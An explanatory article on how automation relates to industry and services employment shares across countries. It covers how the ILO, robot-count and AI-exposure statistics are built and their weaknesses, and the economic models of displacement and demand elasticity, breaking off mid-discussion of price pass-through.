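# Automation and employment shares in industry and services across countries

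## What employment shares measure and how they have moved

Structural change is the long-run movement of workers and output between agriculture, industry and services. Almost every country that has grown rich has gone through it. Workers leave farms, and industry employs many of them for some decades. Industry's share of employment then peaks and falls while services keep growing. In the United States in 2025, fewer than one in five workers had a job in industry and about four in five worked in services.

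Automation, the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers did before, is one cause of the later stage of this movement. Trade, changes in what people buy and the contracting-out of work all push in the same direction, and their effects look much the same in the statistics.

Most studies use the employment share, the percentage of a country's employed people who work in a given sector. Its value depends a good deal on who is counted as working in the sector and who is counted as employed.

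### Sectors and their codes

Statistical offices sort workplaces using the United Nations' International Standard Industrial Classification of All Economic Activities (ISIC). Its fourth revision, from 2008, has sections lettered A to U.

| Sector | ISIC Rev. 4 sections | Activities |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | A | Farming, forestry, hunting, fishing |
| Industry | B to F | Mining (B), manufacturing (C), electricity and gas (D), water and waste (E), construction (F) |
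| Services | G to U | Everything else, from shops and transport to finance, health, schools and government |

Our World in Data's *Share of employment in agriculture* (2026) lists the codes for agriculture, and the World Bank's *Employment in industry (% of total employment) (modeled ILO estimate)* lists those for industry. Both series come from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, which uses national surveys and fills the gaps with statistical estimates.

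Anyone who worked for at least an hour in the survey week, for an employer or for themselves, counts as employed, so a shop assistant working ten hours a week counts as much as a welder working forty. Workers are classified by their employer's activity, whatever their occupation, so an accountant on a carmaker's payroll is an industrial worker. If the carmaker outsources its bookkeeping and the accountant moves to the outside firm, the accountant becomes a service worker, and industry's share falls even though no work has been automated.

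Manufacturing is only one part of industry, section C, though the two are easily confused. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, uses this definition of manufacturing in *Manufacturing employment as a proportion of total employment*, an indicator it maintains for the Sustainable Development Goals. In 2022 industry employed about 24% of the world's workers, according to Intelpoint's *Employment distribution worldwide in 2022*, while manufacturing employed 13.8%, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). Roughly two in five industrial workers were therefore in construction, mining, or electricity and water supply.

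Manufacturing's share of employment and industry's share can move in opposite directions. Between 2015 and 2024, manufacturing's share fell by a full percentage point in Central and Southern Asia. Over the same years, industry's share rose from 24.9% to 25.4% in India, which has most of that region's people, according to HistorySaid's *India Average Industry Employment 1991-2025*. Comparing a region with a single country is loose, but growth in construction, which counts as industry, is the most likely explanation for the difference. Because the Indian industry figure includes many construction workers, it is a poor measure of the effect of factory robots.

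### The rise and fall of industry's share

In most countries, industry's share of employment rises with income per person, peaks at a middle level of income, and then falls as income keeps growing. Our World in Data's *Are emerging economies deindustrializing too quickly?* (2017) plots industry's employment share against income per person for more than 40 countries. Agriculture's share falls and services' share rises throughout. The same pattern appears across countries in a single year, with the lowest industrial shares among the poorest and the richest.

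The height of the hump in industry's share of employment varies widely. Belgium, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom all had more than 40% of their workers in industry before the decline began. Outside Europe, only Mauritius and Taiwan had reached comparable levels when Our World in Data drew its chart. Some countries, such as Colombia, do not fit the pattern. Others have moved into services much earlier in their development. In 2007, South Africa had about the same income per person as Italy in 1960, but almost twice the share of workers in services. The economist Dani Rodrik and others call this early shift premature deindustrialisation.

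Deindustrialisation is a sustained fall in the share of employment or output in manufacturing or industry, so any use of the term needs to specify the measure. In South Korea, industry's share of employment peaked in 1992, but its share of output had still not peaked by the time of a 2017 analysis. The country was therefore deindustrialising in those years by employment but not by output.

The hump in industry's employment share does not appear in the world total. Voronoi's *The Service Sector now Represents about Half of Global Employment* (2024), a chart of ILO data, shows services rising from 34% of world employment in 1991 to 51% in 2019, while agriculture fell from 44% to 27% and industry was at 22% in both years. Intelpoint's figure of 24% for industry in 2022 probably reflects a later edition of the estimates rather than an industrial revival. The world share is flat because large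 movements in different countries cancel out, as the national figures show.

| Economy | Industry's employment share, earlier | Industry's employment share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 35.1% (1991) | 14.0% |
| European Union | 30.3% (average, 1991–2010) | 23.9% |
| United States | 24.4% (1991) | 18.9% |
| China | 23.8% (average, 1991–2010) | 31.8% |
| India | 17.3% (average, 1991–2010) | 25.8% |
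| Côte d'Ivoire | 11.4% (2020) | 14.3% |

These numbers come from the World Bank's series, as reprinted by the statistics aggregator HistorySaid. The 1991–2010 averages are calculated by taking the yearly values from 2011 onward out of HistorySaid's 35-year means.

According to the yearly values in HistorySaid's *United States Industry Employment* (2026), industry's share of US employment fell 5.5 percentage points between 1991 and 2025, with 4.8 points of that decline occurring by 2011. Since then the share has stayed between 18.9% and 19.8%. Over the same period, the services share rose from 72.7% to 79.6%, according to HistorySaid's *United States Services Employment*. Services gained more than industry lost, and the rest of the gain came from farming. Any explanation that ties industry's decline to one technology has to fit both the steep fall before 2011 and the small change since.

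Industry's share of employment fell furthest in Singapore, by 21 percentage points in 34 years, according to HistorySaid's *Singapore Industry Employment*. Singapore has almost no farms, so nearly all of the remaining 86% of its workers are in services. In the European Union, the share has declined slowly, falling in all but one of the years since 2011, according to HistorySaid's *European Union Average Industry Employment 1991-2025*.

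Industry's share of employment was still rising in China and India. HistorySaid's *China Average Industry Employment 1991-2025* shows China's share falling from 30.3% in 2012 to 29.3% in 2015, then climbing to 31.8%, so a researcher writing in 2015 could easily have concluded that it had peaked. HistorySaid's *Côte d'Ivoire Industry Employment 2020s* shows a low but rising share in Côte d'Ivoire, the poorest of the six countries. However, the ILO fills gaps in national surveys with estimates, so short movements are less reliable in countries with few surveys.

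The divergence between output and jobs is clearer in manufacturing alone. Manufacturing's share of world employment fell from 14.3% in 2015 to 13.7% in 2025, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*. Over the same period, manufacturing output per person in the world's population rose by 18.1% after inflation, and manufacturing's share of world output stayed at about 15.6%. The employment share varies widely by region. In 2025 it was 16.1% in Asia and the Pacific and 20% in Eastern Asia, as Lennon (2026) reported for UN News in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*.

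Automation would produce more output from a smaller share of the workforce. But the UN's Extended Report, in a passage by UNIDO and the ILO, lists automation alongside geopolitical tension, economic sanctions, shifts in supply chains and wider technological change, without weighting any of them. These are all plausible causes, but the list does little to explain the decline in the employment share, because almost any mixture of them would fit it.

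### A slower movement between sectors

Structural change has slowed, according to the ILO's *Employment and Social Trends 2026*, published in January 2026. The ILO's press release for the study, *Global job quality stagnates despite resilient growth*, describes the slower shift into higher-value industries and services as a major obstacle to better jobs and higher productivity. The press release gives no figure for the slowdown. According to *Employment and Social Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a summary by the Indian exam-preparation company Drishti IAS, the pace at which workers move across sectors has halved worldwide over the last two decades.

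The worldwide slowdown in workers changing sectors is mainly a slowdown in people leaving farming. Since 1991 the largest net movement has been from farming into services, while industry's share has stayed flat. The slowdown is therefore not evidence against automation, and it is almost no help in judging what robots do to a factory in Germany. It is bad news for poor countries, where leaving farming has been a route to better pay.

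The ILO also projects world unemployment at 4.9% in 2026, or 186 million people, about the same as the year before. That is mildly reassuring about mass joblessness, but the unemployment rate doesn't show what kind of work people have. About 2.1 billion people are likely to hold informal jobs, without proper legal or social protection.

### What a falling share leaves out

Much of the public argument about machines and jobs treats three different events as one. Automation is the use of machines or software. Task displacement is the transfer of a task from workers to machines, whether or not anyone loses a job. Job loss is a worker's separation from a job.

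When a car plant installs robots to do its welding, the change is called task displacement. The welders lose their jobs if the company lets them go, but not if it retrains them as inspectors and machine minders. The plant could also keep everyone but stop replacing workers who retire, shrinking its workforce by a third in ten years without dismissing anyone. Job loss can also happen without automation, as when a plant closes because its customers have switched to a foreign supplier.

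An employment share does not measure any of these events. For example, industry's share is 30% in an economy with 30 industrial workers and 70 service workers. Three things might happen to this economy.

| What happens | Industry | Services | Unemployed | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Five industrial workers lose their jobs and stay unemployed | 25 | 70 | 5 | 25/95 = 26.3% |
| (b) The five move into service jobs | 25 | 75 | 0 | 25/100 = 25% |
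| (c) Nobody leaves industry, and services add 20 jobs | 30 | 90 | 0 | 30/120 = 25% |

The share falls least in (a), even though that is the worst outcome for the workers, because the five who become unemployed drop out of both the numerator and the denominator. Services rise from 70% to 73.7% of employment in (a) without adding a job.

Industry's share of employment is the same whether or not the five keep looking for work. *Work and Employment* (Rohenkohl, Arriagada and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) gives the usual division of the working-age population into people with work, people without work who are looking for it, and people outside the labour force, such as students, retired people and those too ill to work. If the five stop looking, they leave the labour force and the unemployment rate returns to zero, but industry's share remains 26.3%. Only a measure that compares the employed with the whole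 working-age population would still show that five people have stopped working.

Cases (b) and (c) give the same share, but in (b) five people have had to change sector, perhaps for lower pay, while in (c) industrial workers are unaffected and the economy has 20 more jobs. Head counts distinguish the two, since industry has 25 workers in (b) and 30 in (c). But head counts don't show whether workers moved between sectors. If five industrial workers retire and five school-leavers take jobs in shops, the totals are the same as in (b), though nobody has lost a job. Distinguishing this from (b) requires following individual people.

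The arithmetic behind (c) applies generally. If *I* is the number of industrial workers and *E* is total employment, the share *I/E* falls whenever *I* grows more slowly than *E*, even if *I* is growing. The fall in the American share from 24.4% to 18.9% over 34 years is compatible with a constant number of industrial workers if total employment grew by 29%, or about 0.75% a year. Manufacturing's share of world employment fell slightly between 2015 and 2025, which is compatible with a constant number of manufacturing workers if total employment grew by 4.4% over the decade. The world's workforce almost certainly grew faster than that, so the world's factories probably had more workers in 2025 than in 2015.

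Automation could have played a part in any of the three cases or in none. Robots might have taken over a third of the tasks in (c) while rising sales kept all 30 workers busy, and cheaper imports might account for all the layoffs in (a). So a falling industrial share, even a large and well-measured one, doesn't show how much of the shift comes from automation or what happened to the workers.

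## How the figures on jobs, robots and AI are made

Researchers compare countries' figures on jobs and machines to separate automation from the other causes of a fall in industry's share of jobs. Many of these figures are estimates, and the errors can be large. Manufacturing's share of jobs in Ethiopia either fell or rose after 2005, depending on the survey used. A new count of China's factory workers moved the country from 3rd to 22nd in the world ranking of robots per worker.

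### From household survey to employment share

Employment shares usually come from household surveys. A national statistical office interviews adults in a sample of households, asking whether they worked in the past week and what their workplace makes or does. The office gives each workplace an ISIC industry code and scales the answers up to the whole population. Every year, usually in the second quarter, the ILO sends statistical offices and labour ministries a questionnaire to collect the results, according to UNIDO's *Goal 9*, a technical note on the UN's manufacturing indicator. For some countries, the ILO works from the individual survey records instead.

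The World Bank then copies the ILO's figures into its own database, and Our World in Data copies them from the World Bank. For Our World in Data's *Industry jobs as a share of total employment* (2026), these two steps took place in January and February 2026. A percentage that appears on all three websites therefore comes from a single source.

Some countries have no household survey and instead send questionnaires to employers. These miss the self-employed, unpaid family workers and usually the smallest firms. Most farmers in poor countries belong to one of those groups, so farming's share of employment comes out far too low and industry's too high. Some countries leave out soldiers and others count them in services, but this rarely matters much. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026), a study of AI and jobs across countries, found that the armed forces make up a median of 0.42% of workers in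 the 113 countries that report them. In Iraq they make up 5.11%, so leaving them out would raise an industrial share of 20% to 21.1%.

A country's employment shares depend on who counts as employed. In 2013 the international conference that sets labour statistics standards narrowed employment to work for pay or profit, so farmers who grow food mainly for their own families no longer count. Suppose 100 people work, 15 of them in industry and 60 on farms, and 20 of the farmers feed only their own households. Industry's share is 15% under the old definition and 18.75% under the new one, though nobody has changed jobs. *A manufacturing renaissance?* (Kruse, Mensah and colleagues, 2021) describes the ILO's estimates as following the narrow definition. According to Our World in Data's 2026 notes on the same series, employment includes subsistence farming. Either the ILO has changed its practice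 or one of the descriptions is wrong, and anyone comparing two editions of the estimates for a poor country needs to find out which.

### How the ILO fills the gaps

The ILO publishes modelled employment figures for 189 countries for every year, although many countries have surveys for only some years and a few have none. It keeps a national figure only if it comes from a suitable kind of survey, covers the whole country and a comparable age range, and shows no break in method. It fills in the missing values with a statistical model, a process economists call imputation.

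In the 2021 edition, the ILO first estimated sector shares for countries with no usable data by regression across other countries. The explanatory variables were demography, income per person, economic structure and each sector's share of value added (its output minus the goods and services it buys in). The ILO then estimated how the shares moved from year to year, using the business cycle, economic structure and demography, and adjusted them to sum to 100%. To choose among models, it generally uses cross-validation, which means hiding some of the known figures, predicting them with each model and preferring the model with the smallest errors.

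An imputed industrial share thus largely reflects the country's income and output, so regressing it on income partly recovers the ILO's model. The World Bank warns in its notes on the series that imputed values are highly uncertain and unsuitable for comparing or ranking countries. According to UNIDO, the ILO uses imputed country values for the UN's manufacturing indicator only to calculate regional and global totals, and does not report them for individual countries. The World Bank's series mixes imputed values with survey results.

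The ILO's database has data on manufacturing's share of employment for around 170 countries and territories, while its models cover 189, so roughly one country in ten has only imputed values. The proportion of imputed years must be higher, because many of the 170 do not run a survey every year. Figures on occupations, which come from much the same surveys, suggest how old a country's latest data can be. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which presents an index of how much work people could hand to AI agents, found that 173 countries report employment by occupation but only 151 have done so for 2019 or later.

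Real survey data can also mislead. In the ILO's estimates for Burkina Faso, farming's share of employment falls from about 80% in 2006 to about 30% from 2014 onwards. Kruse and colleagues traced the drop to the labour force surveys of 2014 and 2018, which took place in the dry season.

### Databases built for research

Kruse and colleagues used the Economic Transformation Database (ETD), which the Groningen Growth and Development Centre built with the UN research institute UNU-WIDER. The ETD's makers prefer population censuses to labour force surveys, because a census covers everyone and gives a more reliable breakdown by sector. A census comes only every five or ten years, so they need another source for the years between.

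de Vries, Arfelt and colleagues (2021), in *The Economic Transformation Database (ETD)*, set out the rule for those years. The censuses fix the average growth rate and a yearly survey supplies the ups and downs around it. Suppose a sector's employment doubles between censuses ten years apart, which is growth of about 7% a year. If the survey shows average growth of 3% but 8% in one particular year, the database gives that year about 12%: the census average plus the 5 points by which the survey beat its own average.

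Where no yearly survey exists, the researchers either use the ILO's modelled trends or assume that output per worker grew smoothly between censuses and calculate employment from output. Because some figures rely on the ILO's trends, the two databases are not fully independent checks on each other. Assuming smooth growth spreads a sudden burst of automation evenly over the decade, so the data cannot show when it happened.

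Ethiopia shows how much judgement goes into the database. Its labour force surveys of 2005 and 2013 imply that manufacturing employment grew by 2.7% a year and total employment by 3.8%, so manufacturing's share fell. But surveys of small workshops show employment growing by 14.6% a year between 2006 and 2014, and censuses of larger factories show 15.3% a year for 2010–15. Kruse and colleagues combined the factory censuses with household and workshop surveys, following earlier work on Ethiopia. De Vries and colleagues give 13 of the 51 countries, including Ethiopia, India and Nigeria, a B grade, which means that measurement error and later revisions are likely to be larger.

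EU KLEMS (capital, labour, energy, materials and services) is the usual source for rich countries. It covers the 27 EU states, the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom from 1995 to 2021, according to The Productivity Institute's *Global Productivity Trends*. It divides manufacturing into 13 industries, whereas the ETD has a single figure for the whole sector. The newest edition, Luiss Lab of Economics and Energy Transition's *EUKLEMS & INTANProd* (2025), adds spending that national accounts leave out, such as staff training, brands and the reorganisation of firms. Companies often spend on training and reorganisation when they install new machines, so a study without these figures may attribute the effects of that spending to the machines.

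Finer data on factories in poorer countries come mainly from UNIDO's INDSTAT, a collection of national industrial surveys. The surveys generally leave out firms with fewer than five or ten employees, so they miss the small workshops that employ many Africans. Bekhti (2025), in *Mapping Structural Change in Manufacturing*, found worse problems in the raw files. Some statistical offices switch between counting employees and counting everyone who works. Some report textiles alone in one year and textiles with clothing in another, and Bekhti counted more than 134 such combinations. Bekhti argues that work on the uncorrected series is likely to be wrong. Bekhti's own database, STiM, merges these categories into 12 industries.

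| Source | Countries | Years | Sectors | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO modelled estimates | 189 | 1991–2025 | 14, which the World Bank reports as 3 | Imputed values mixed with survey results |
| ETD | 51 in Asia, Africa and Latin America | 1990–2018 | 12, with manufacturing as one | No western Europe, United States or Canada |
| EU KLEMS | 30 rich or fairly rich countries | 1995–2021 | 40, with 13 in manufacturing | No developing countries outside the EU |
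| STiM | More than 145 | 1963–2019 | 12, all in manufacturing | Small firms; no services |

Japan is the only country in both the ETD and EU KLEMS. The Groningen centre's *Economic Transformation Database* page lists an update in September 2023, but the series still end in 2018. EU KLEMS ends in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so neither database covers the present wave of AI.

### Counting robots

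Nearly all cross-country research on robots relies on the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, which collects sales figures from robot suppliers. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026), the world's factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. They installed more than 600,000 that year, including 354,000 (59%) in China. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, so the world total now depends heavily on how well those companies report their sales.

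Suppliers know how many robots they sell, but not how many their customers still use. The IFR assumes that each robot works for 12 years and then leaves the stock. Many economists prefer the perpetual inventory method, which starts from last year's stock, subtracts a fixed percentage for wear, often 10%, and adds the year's new machines. If a factory buys 100 robots and never buys another, the IFR's method counts 100 for 12 years and then none. With 10% depreciation, 35 remain after ten years and 28 after 12.

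Neither method is based on a count of scrapped robots, and the choice between them affects the world total. The IFR's rounded figures imply that about 190,000 robots left the stock in 2025, or 4% of those in use at the end of 2024. Subtracting 10% instead would have removed about 460,000 and reduced the stock's growth from 9% to 3%.

The IFR also sorts robots by the industry that buys them, but leaves an appreciable number unclassified. Researchers commonly distribute these among industries in proportion to the classified ones. If carmakers have 80 classified robots and food companies have 20, with 50 more unclassified, carmakers are assigned 40 of the 50 and food companies ten. If food companies in fact bought all 50, their estimated total is 30 robots when they have 70. Because robots are concentrated in a few industries, this practice tends to add most to the totals that are already largest.

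The IFR defines an industrial robot as a machine that users can reprogram for different tasks and that moves along at least three axes. This excludes computer-controlled lathes, bottling lines, conveyors, most packing machines and all software, so a brewery with a fully automatic bottling hall may have no robots. A small assembly arm and a machine that lifts car bodies each count as one robot. The IFR keeps separate statistics for service robots, such as those that carry goods in warehouses, so its factory figures are a poor measure of automation in services.

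### The revision of China's robot density

To compare countries of different sizes, the IFR divides the robot stock by the number of manufacturing employees. An error in either number can make the result, called robot density, wrong. The IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) reports that China had 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, up from 402 in 2022. China ranked third in the world, behind South Korea and Singapore and ahead of Germany and Japan.

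The IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*, from April 2026, ranks China 22nd for 2024, with a density of 166. The IFR attributes the new ranking to updated labour market data from China's National Bureau of Statistics. It also reports that China's density grew by 17% over the year, which implies a revised 2023 figure of about 142, less than a third of the figure first published for that year.

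China's reported robot density fell from 470 to 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers because the newer figure counts far more workers. In IFR's *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density*, the federation's president, Takayuki Ito, put China's manufacturing workforce at around 37 million, which at 470 per 10,000 means about 1.7 million robots. The newer release has about 2 million robots, which at 166 per 10,000 means a workforce of about 120 million. The old count therefore left out more than two thirds of the country's factory workers.

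China is large enough that the fall in its figure could have pulled the averages down too. The published world average fell 19%, from 162 for 2023 to 132 for 2024, even though the number of robots grew. South Korea's figure rose 21%, from 1,012 to 1,220, though its factories have installed about the same number of robots each year since 2019. A rise that large is hard to explain without some change in the Korean employment figures too.

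Four economies are enough to show how the revision affects a regression. The table gives each one's robot density in 2023 and the World Bank's figure for industry's share of its employment in 2025.

| Economy | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2023 | Industry's employment share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 770 | 14.0% |
| United States | 295 | 18.9% |
| European Union | 219 | 23.9% |
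| China, as first published | 470 | 31.8% |
| China, after revision | about 142 | 31.8% |

With the original Chinese figure, the best-fitting straight line through the four points shows industry's share of employment falling by 1.3 percentage points for every 100 extra robots, and it accounts for 17% of the variation. With the revised figure, the fall is 2.3 points and the line accounts for 72%. Correcting a single workforce count turned a weak relationship into a strong one. Four points, one of them a city-state, are not evidence of how robots affect jobs, and China would matter less in a sample of 50 countries. But studies that weight countries by population or employment give China a great deal of influence.

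Studies that follow countries over time are safer if they use percentage changes. China's robot density grew by 17% from 2022 to 2023 in the old series and by 17% from 2023 to 2024 in the new one. If the old count missed the same proportion of workers every year, a regression on growth rates gives about the same answer with either series. A regression on absolute changes gives different answers, because over those periods the old series rose by 68 robots per 10,000 employees and the new one by about 24. The old data would therefore make the effect of each additional robot in China look about a third of its true size. Adding the 2024 figure to the end of the old series would be the worst mistake, since density would appear to fall by 65% in a year when China installed 295,000 robots.

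Robot density has another weakness that better Chinese statistics cannot fix, because its denominator is employment. If a country with 10,000 factory workers and 200 robots lays off 2,000 people because of cheap imports, its density rises from 200 to 250 robots per 10,000 workers, although it has added no robots. A regression would then link higher robot density to fewer jobs, even though robots did not cause the layoffs. Researchers can avoid this by dividing by employment in a fixed early year, but an error in that year's count then affects the whole series.

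### Computers, patents and AI exposure

Measures of computers and software cover some of what robot counts miss. EU KLEMS has estimates of ICT capital, the value of the computers, communications equipment and software that an industry owns. Because the measure is in money, it combines payroll systems that replace clerks with design software that helps engineers, although the two may have opposite effects on jobs. It also excludes rented computing power and subscriptions to AI models, which national accounts treat as running costs, so a company that moved its software to the cloud could appear to have less ICT capital.

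Patents cover all kinds of machines, including those that are neither robots nor computers. Researchers search patent texts for descriptions of automation and match the inventions to the industries likely to use them. Patents date inventions well, but they don't show whether anyone bought the machines. Companies also keep many inventions secret, and much software is never patented. A country that imports all its machinery may have highly automated factories but almost no patents.

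Most cross-country figures on AI are exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work the technology could affect. A researcher gives each occupation a score, multiplies it by the occupation's share of a country's employment and adds up the results. If clerks score 0.6 and everyone else 0.1, a country where clerks are 10% of workers scores 0.15, and one where they are 2% scores 0.11. If every country has the same occupation scores, the results differ only because countries have different mixes of occupations, and an accountant with paper ledgers counts as just as exposed as one with modern software.

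The employment data limit these scores as well. *The Delegation Divide* covers 146 countries and excludes those with no figures from 2019 or later. For 126 of the countries it uses about 40 groups of occupations. For the other 20 it uses only the broadest classes, so nurses, teachers, lawyers and programmers all count as professionals and get the same average score. *The Jagged Global Economy* keeps 141 countries and drops six for unreliable data, nine that still use an older classification of occupations and two that report only totals or unclassified workers. Countries with weak statistics are often poor, so the scores probably describe poor countries least well.

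Exposure scores are also assigned to occupations, while employment shares are based on the employer's sector. To estimate the exposure of a country's service sector, a researcher needs to know which occupations its service employers hire, and national totals by occupation do not show this.

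## How automation changes the number of workers an industry needs

The number of workers an industry needs is the labour used per unit of output multiplied by the number of units sold. Automation lowers the labour per unit but usually raises sales by making the product cheaper, so the number of robots alone is not enough to tell whether the industry will gain or lose jobs. Economists call the net effect on the industry's own employment the own-industry effect, to distinguish it from spillovers, which are effects on employment in other industries.

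### Tasks, workers and machines

Economists usually analyse the own-industry effect with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In the model, making a product requires a range of tasks, ordered by how large an advantage people have over machines. Machines do the tasks below a certain point in this order, workers do those above it, and automation raises that point.

Suppose a factory employs 100 people and makes 3,000 chairs a month, and each chair takes ten tasks that require equal amounts of labor. The company buys machines for two of the tasks, so making 3,000 chairs now takes 80 workers. This loss of 20 jobs is the displacement effect. Chairs now cost less to make, and if sales rise by 15% as a result, the factory needs 92 workers. This gain of 12 jobs is the productivity effect. The company may also create new tasks in which people have the advantage, such as programming the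 machines or designing chairs to order. If these tasks employ five people, employment rises to 97. These five jobs are the reinstatement effect. With other numbers, the total could also be above 100.

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker. If a machine does each of the two tasks for €2, a chair costs €84. If it does each for €9.50, a chair costs €99. The machines displace 20 workers in both cases, but a 16% saving can bring in many new customers and a 1% saving very few. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the €9.50 one "so-so technologies". Because they are only just worth buying, they are worse for employment than the highly productive machines that people worry about more.

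Automation often benefits different workers from the ones it harms. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used records of Dutch workers and their employers from 2009 to 2020. Where firms adopted robots, blue-collar workers in routine or replaceable tasks had lower earnings and employment rates, while workers who were only indirectly affected gained. Displaced workers also compete for the remaining tasks. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) argue that the full effect of automation depends on this competition, and that simple comparisons of more and less exposed groups leave out such economy-wide effects.

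### The decomposition and the American record

To apply the model to a whole economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo start from the wage bill, *WL*, which is average pay times the number of workers. It equals total output *Y* times the share of output that goes to workers, *s*. Small changes in the wage bill then split into four parts:

d ln(*WL*) = d ln *Y* + Σ (*s*ᵢ/*s*) d*χ*ᵢ + Σ *ℓ*ᵢ(1 − *σ*)(1 − *s*ᵢ) d ln *ω*ᵢ + Σ *ℓ*ᵢ[(1 − *s*ᵢ)/(1 − *Γ*ᵢ)] d ln *Γ*ᵢ

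For each industry *i*, *χ*ᵢ is its share of total output, *s*ᵢ is labour's share of its output and *ℓ*ᵢ is its share of the economy's wage bill. *ω*ᵢ is the cost of labour relative to machines, adjusted for how productive each is. The elasticity of substitution *σ* measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. *Γ*ᵢ is the task content of production, roughly the fraction of tasks that workers do.

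| Term | Name | In words |
|---|---|---|
| d ln *Y* | Productivity effect | Higher total output raises the demand for labour |
| Σ (*s*ᵢ/*s*) d*χ*ᵢ | Composition effect | Output moves towards industries that spend more, or less, of their income on wages |
| Σ *ℓ*ᵢ(1 − *σ*)(1 − *s*ᵢ) d ln *ω*ᵢ | Substitution effect | Workers become dearer or cheaper relative to machines, with the dividing line fixed |
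| Σ *ℓ*ᵢ[(1 − *s*ᵢ)/(1 − *Γ*ᵢ)] d ln *Γ*ᵢ | Change in task content | Automation lowers *Γ* (displacement) and new tasks raise it (reinstatement) |

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how automation and new tasks affected the demand for labour in the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, the displacement of workers by automation lowered demand by about 0.48% a year, and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement lowered demand by 0.70% a year, and new tasks raised it by 0.35%. The change was sharpest in manufacturing, where displacement lowered demand by about 1.1% a year after 1987, or about 30% over the three decades. These figures measure the wage bill, so they combine changes in pay with changes in employment.

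*Technology Task and wage bill changes in the EU countries* (2022) later applied the method to EU countries. It warns that the balance between the opposing effects varies by period and by country, so a new wave of technology may not have the same good outcome as an earlier one.

The weakest part of the decomposition is the measurement of new tasks, because nobody counts tasks directly. Acemoglu and Restrepo took the change in each industry's labour share, removed the part that wages and machine prices could explain, and treated the remainder as a change in task content. They counted a negative remainder over a five-year window as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement. An industry that automated heavily and created many new tasks in the same five years would therefore seem to have done little of either. If a few companies gained market power and paid out less of their revenue in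 wages, the method would wrongly count the fall in labour share as automation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo checked the remainder against outside evidence from 61 industries. Industries that added more robots had larger falls in task content, and this relationship was about four fifths as large after they controlled for Chinese imports and offshoring. Industries with more new job titles, or more growth in new occupations, had larger rises. These results are encouraging, but robots alone accounted for only 18% of the variation between industries, and each of the four measures of new tasks accounted for between 8% and 14%. The displacement estimates are therefore better supported than the reinstatement estimates, but neither set is precise.

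### How much more customers buy

The 15% rise in the chair factory's sales was an assumption. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, argues that the size of this rise determines whether an industry gains or loses jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019), he assumes that competition makes prices fall in proportion to the labour saved. The outcome then depends on the price elasticity of demand, written *η*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

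Suppose automation cuts the labour needed per unit by 20% and the price also falls by 20%. If the price elasticity of demand is *η*, sales are multiplied by 0.8 to the power −*η*. Employment is labour per unit times sales, so it is multiplied by 0.8 to the power (1 − *η*). Employment falls by 10.6% at *η* = 0.5, stays the same at *η* = 1, and rises by 11.8% at *η* = 1.5. When *η* is above 1, faster automation makes employment grow faster.

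Bessen's evidence comes from three American industries over as much as two centuries. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth took roughly three times as much labour. Cotton textiles boomed after the power loom arrived in 1814, steel after the Bessemer process in 1856, and cars after Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. In each industry, employment rose for decades and then fell. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven textiles and from more than 500,000 to 100,000 in steel.

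The table gives Bessen's rough estimates of the elasticity at the start and end of his data. The last column applies the 20% example to each estimate, on the assumption that the elasticity stays constant while the price falls.

| Industry | Year | Price elasticity of demand | Employment after a 20% cut in labour per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 1810 | 2.13 | +29% |
| Cotton textiles | 1995 | 0.02 | −20% |
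| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | +74% |
| Steel | 1982 | 0.16 | −17% |
| Cars | 1910 | 6.77 | +262% |
| Cars | 2007 | 0.15 | −17% |

Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2019) explains this pattern by noting that people put a product to many uses and value each use differently. When cloth is expensive, a family buys one set of clothes. As the price falls, it buys a second set, and later curtains. Eventually the family has all the cloth it wants, and further price cuts barely increase sales. Bessen calls this demand satiated. The same kind of machine that increased the textile workforce in 1850 therefore reduced it in 1990.

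Bessen's demand curves explain at least 98% of the variation in consumption in each industry, but this is weaker evidence for his model than it seems, because two series that both trend for a century nearly always fit each other closely. He also chose three industries where employment rose and then fell, and an industry whose demand never took off would not show this pattern. The timing of the model's errors is better evidence for it. Employment falls below the predictions in textiles after 1995 and in steel after 1982, when imports gained a larger share of the American market, and the model does not treat foreign competition as a cause of satiation.

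Demand affects employment only while people still do some of the work. If machines do every task, labour per unit is zero and higher sales do not bring workers back. Bessen found that complete automation is rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had largely eliminated only one, lift operator, by 2010.

### Prices, rivals and exports

Bessen's rule depends on companies passing the whole saving on to customers. They did so over the very long run in American cotton textiles, where output per hour rose more than 800-fold between 1810 and 2011 and inflation-adjusted prices fell by about the same factor. They may not do so over a single decade of robot purchases. If a company in the 20% example keeps half the saving as profit, the price falls by 10%, and at *η* = 1.5 employment falls by 6.3% instead of rising by 11.8%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.1 for employment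 to stay the same.

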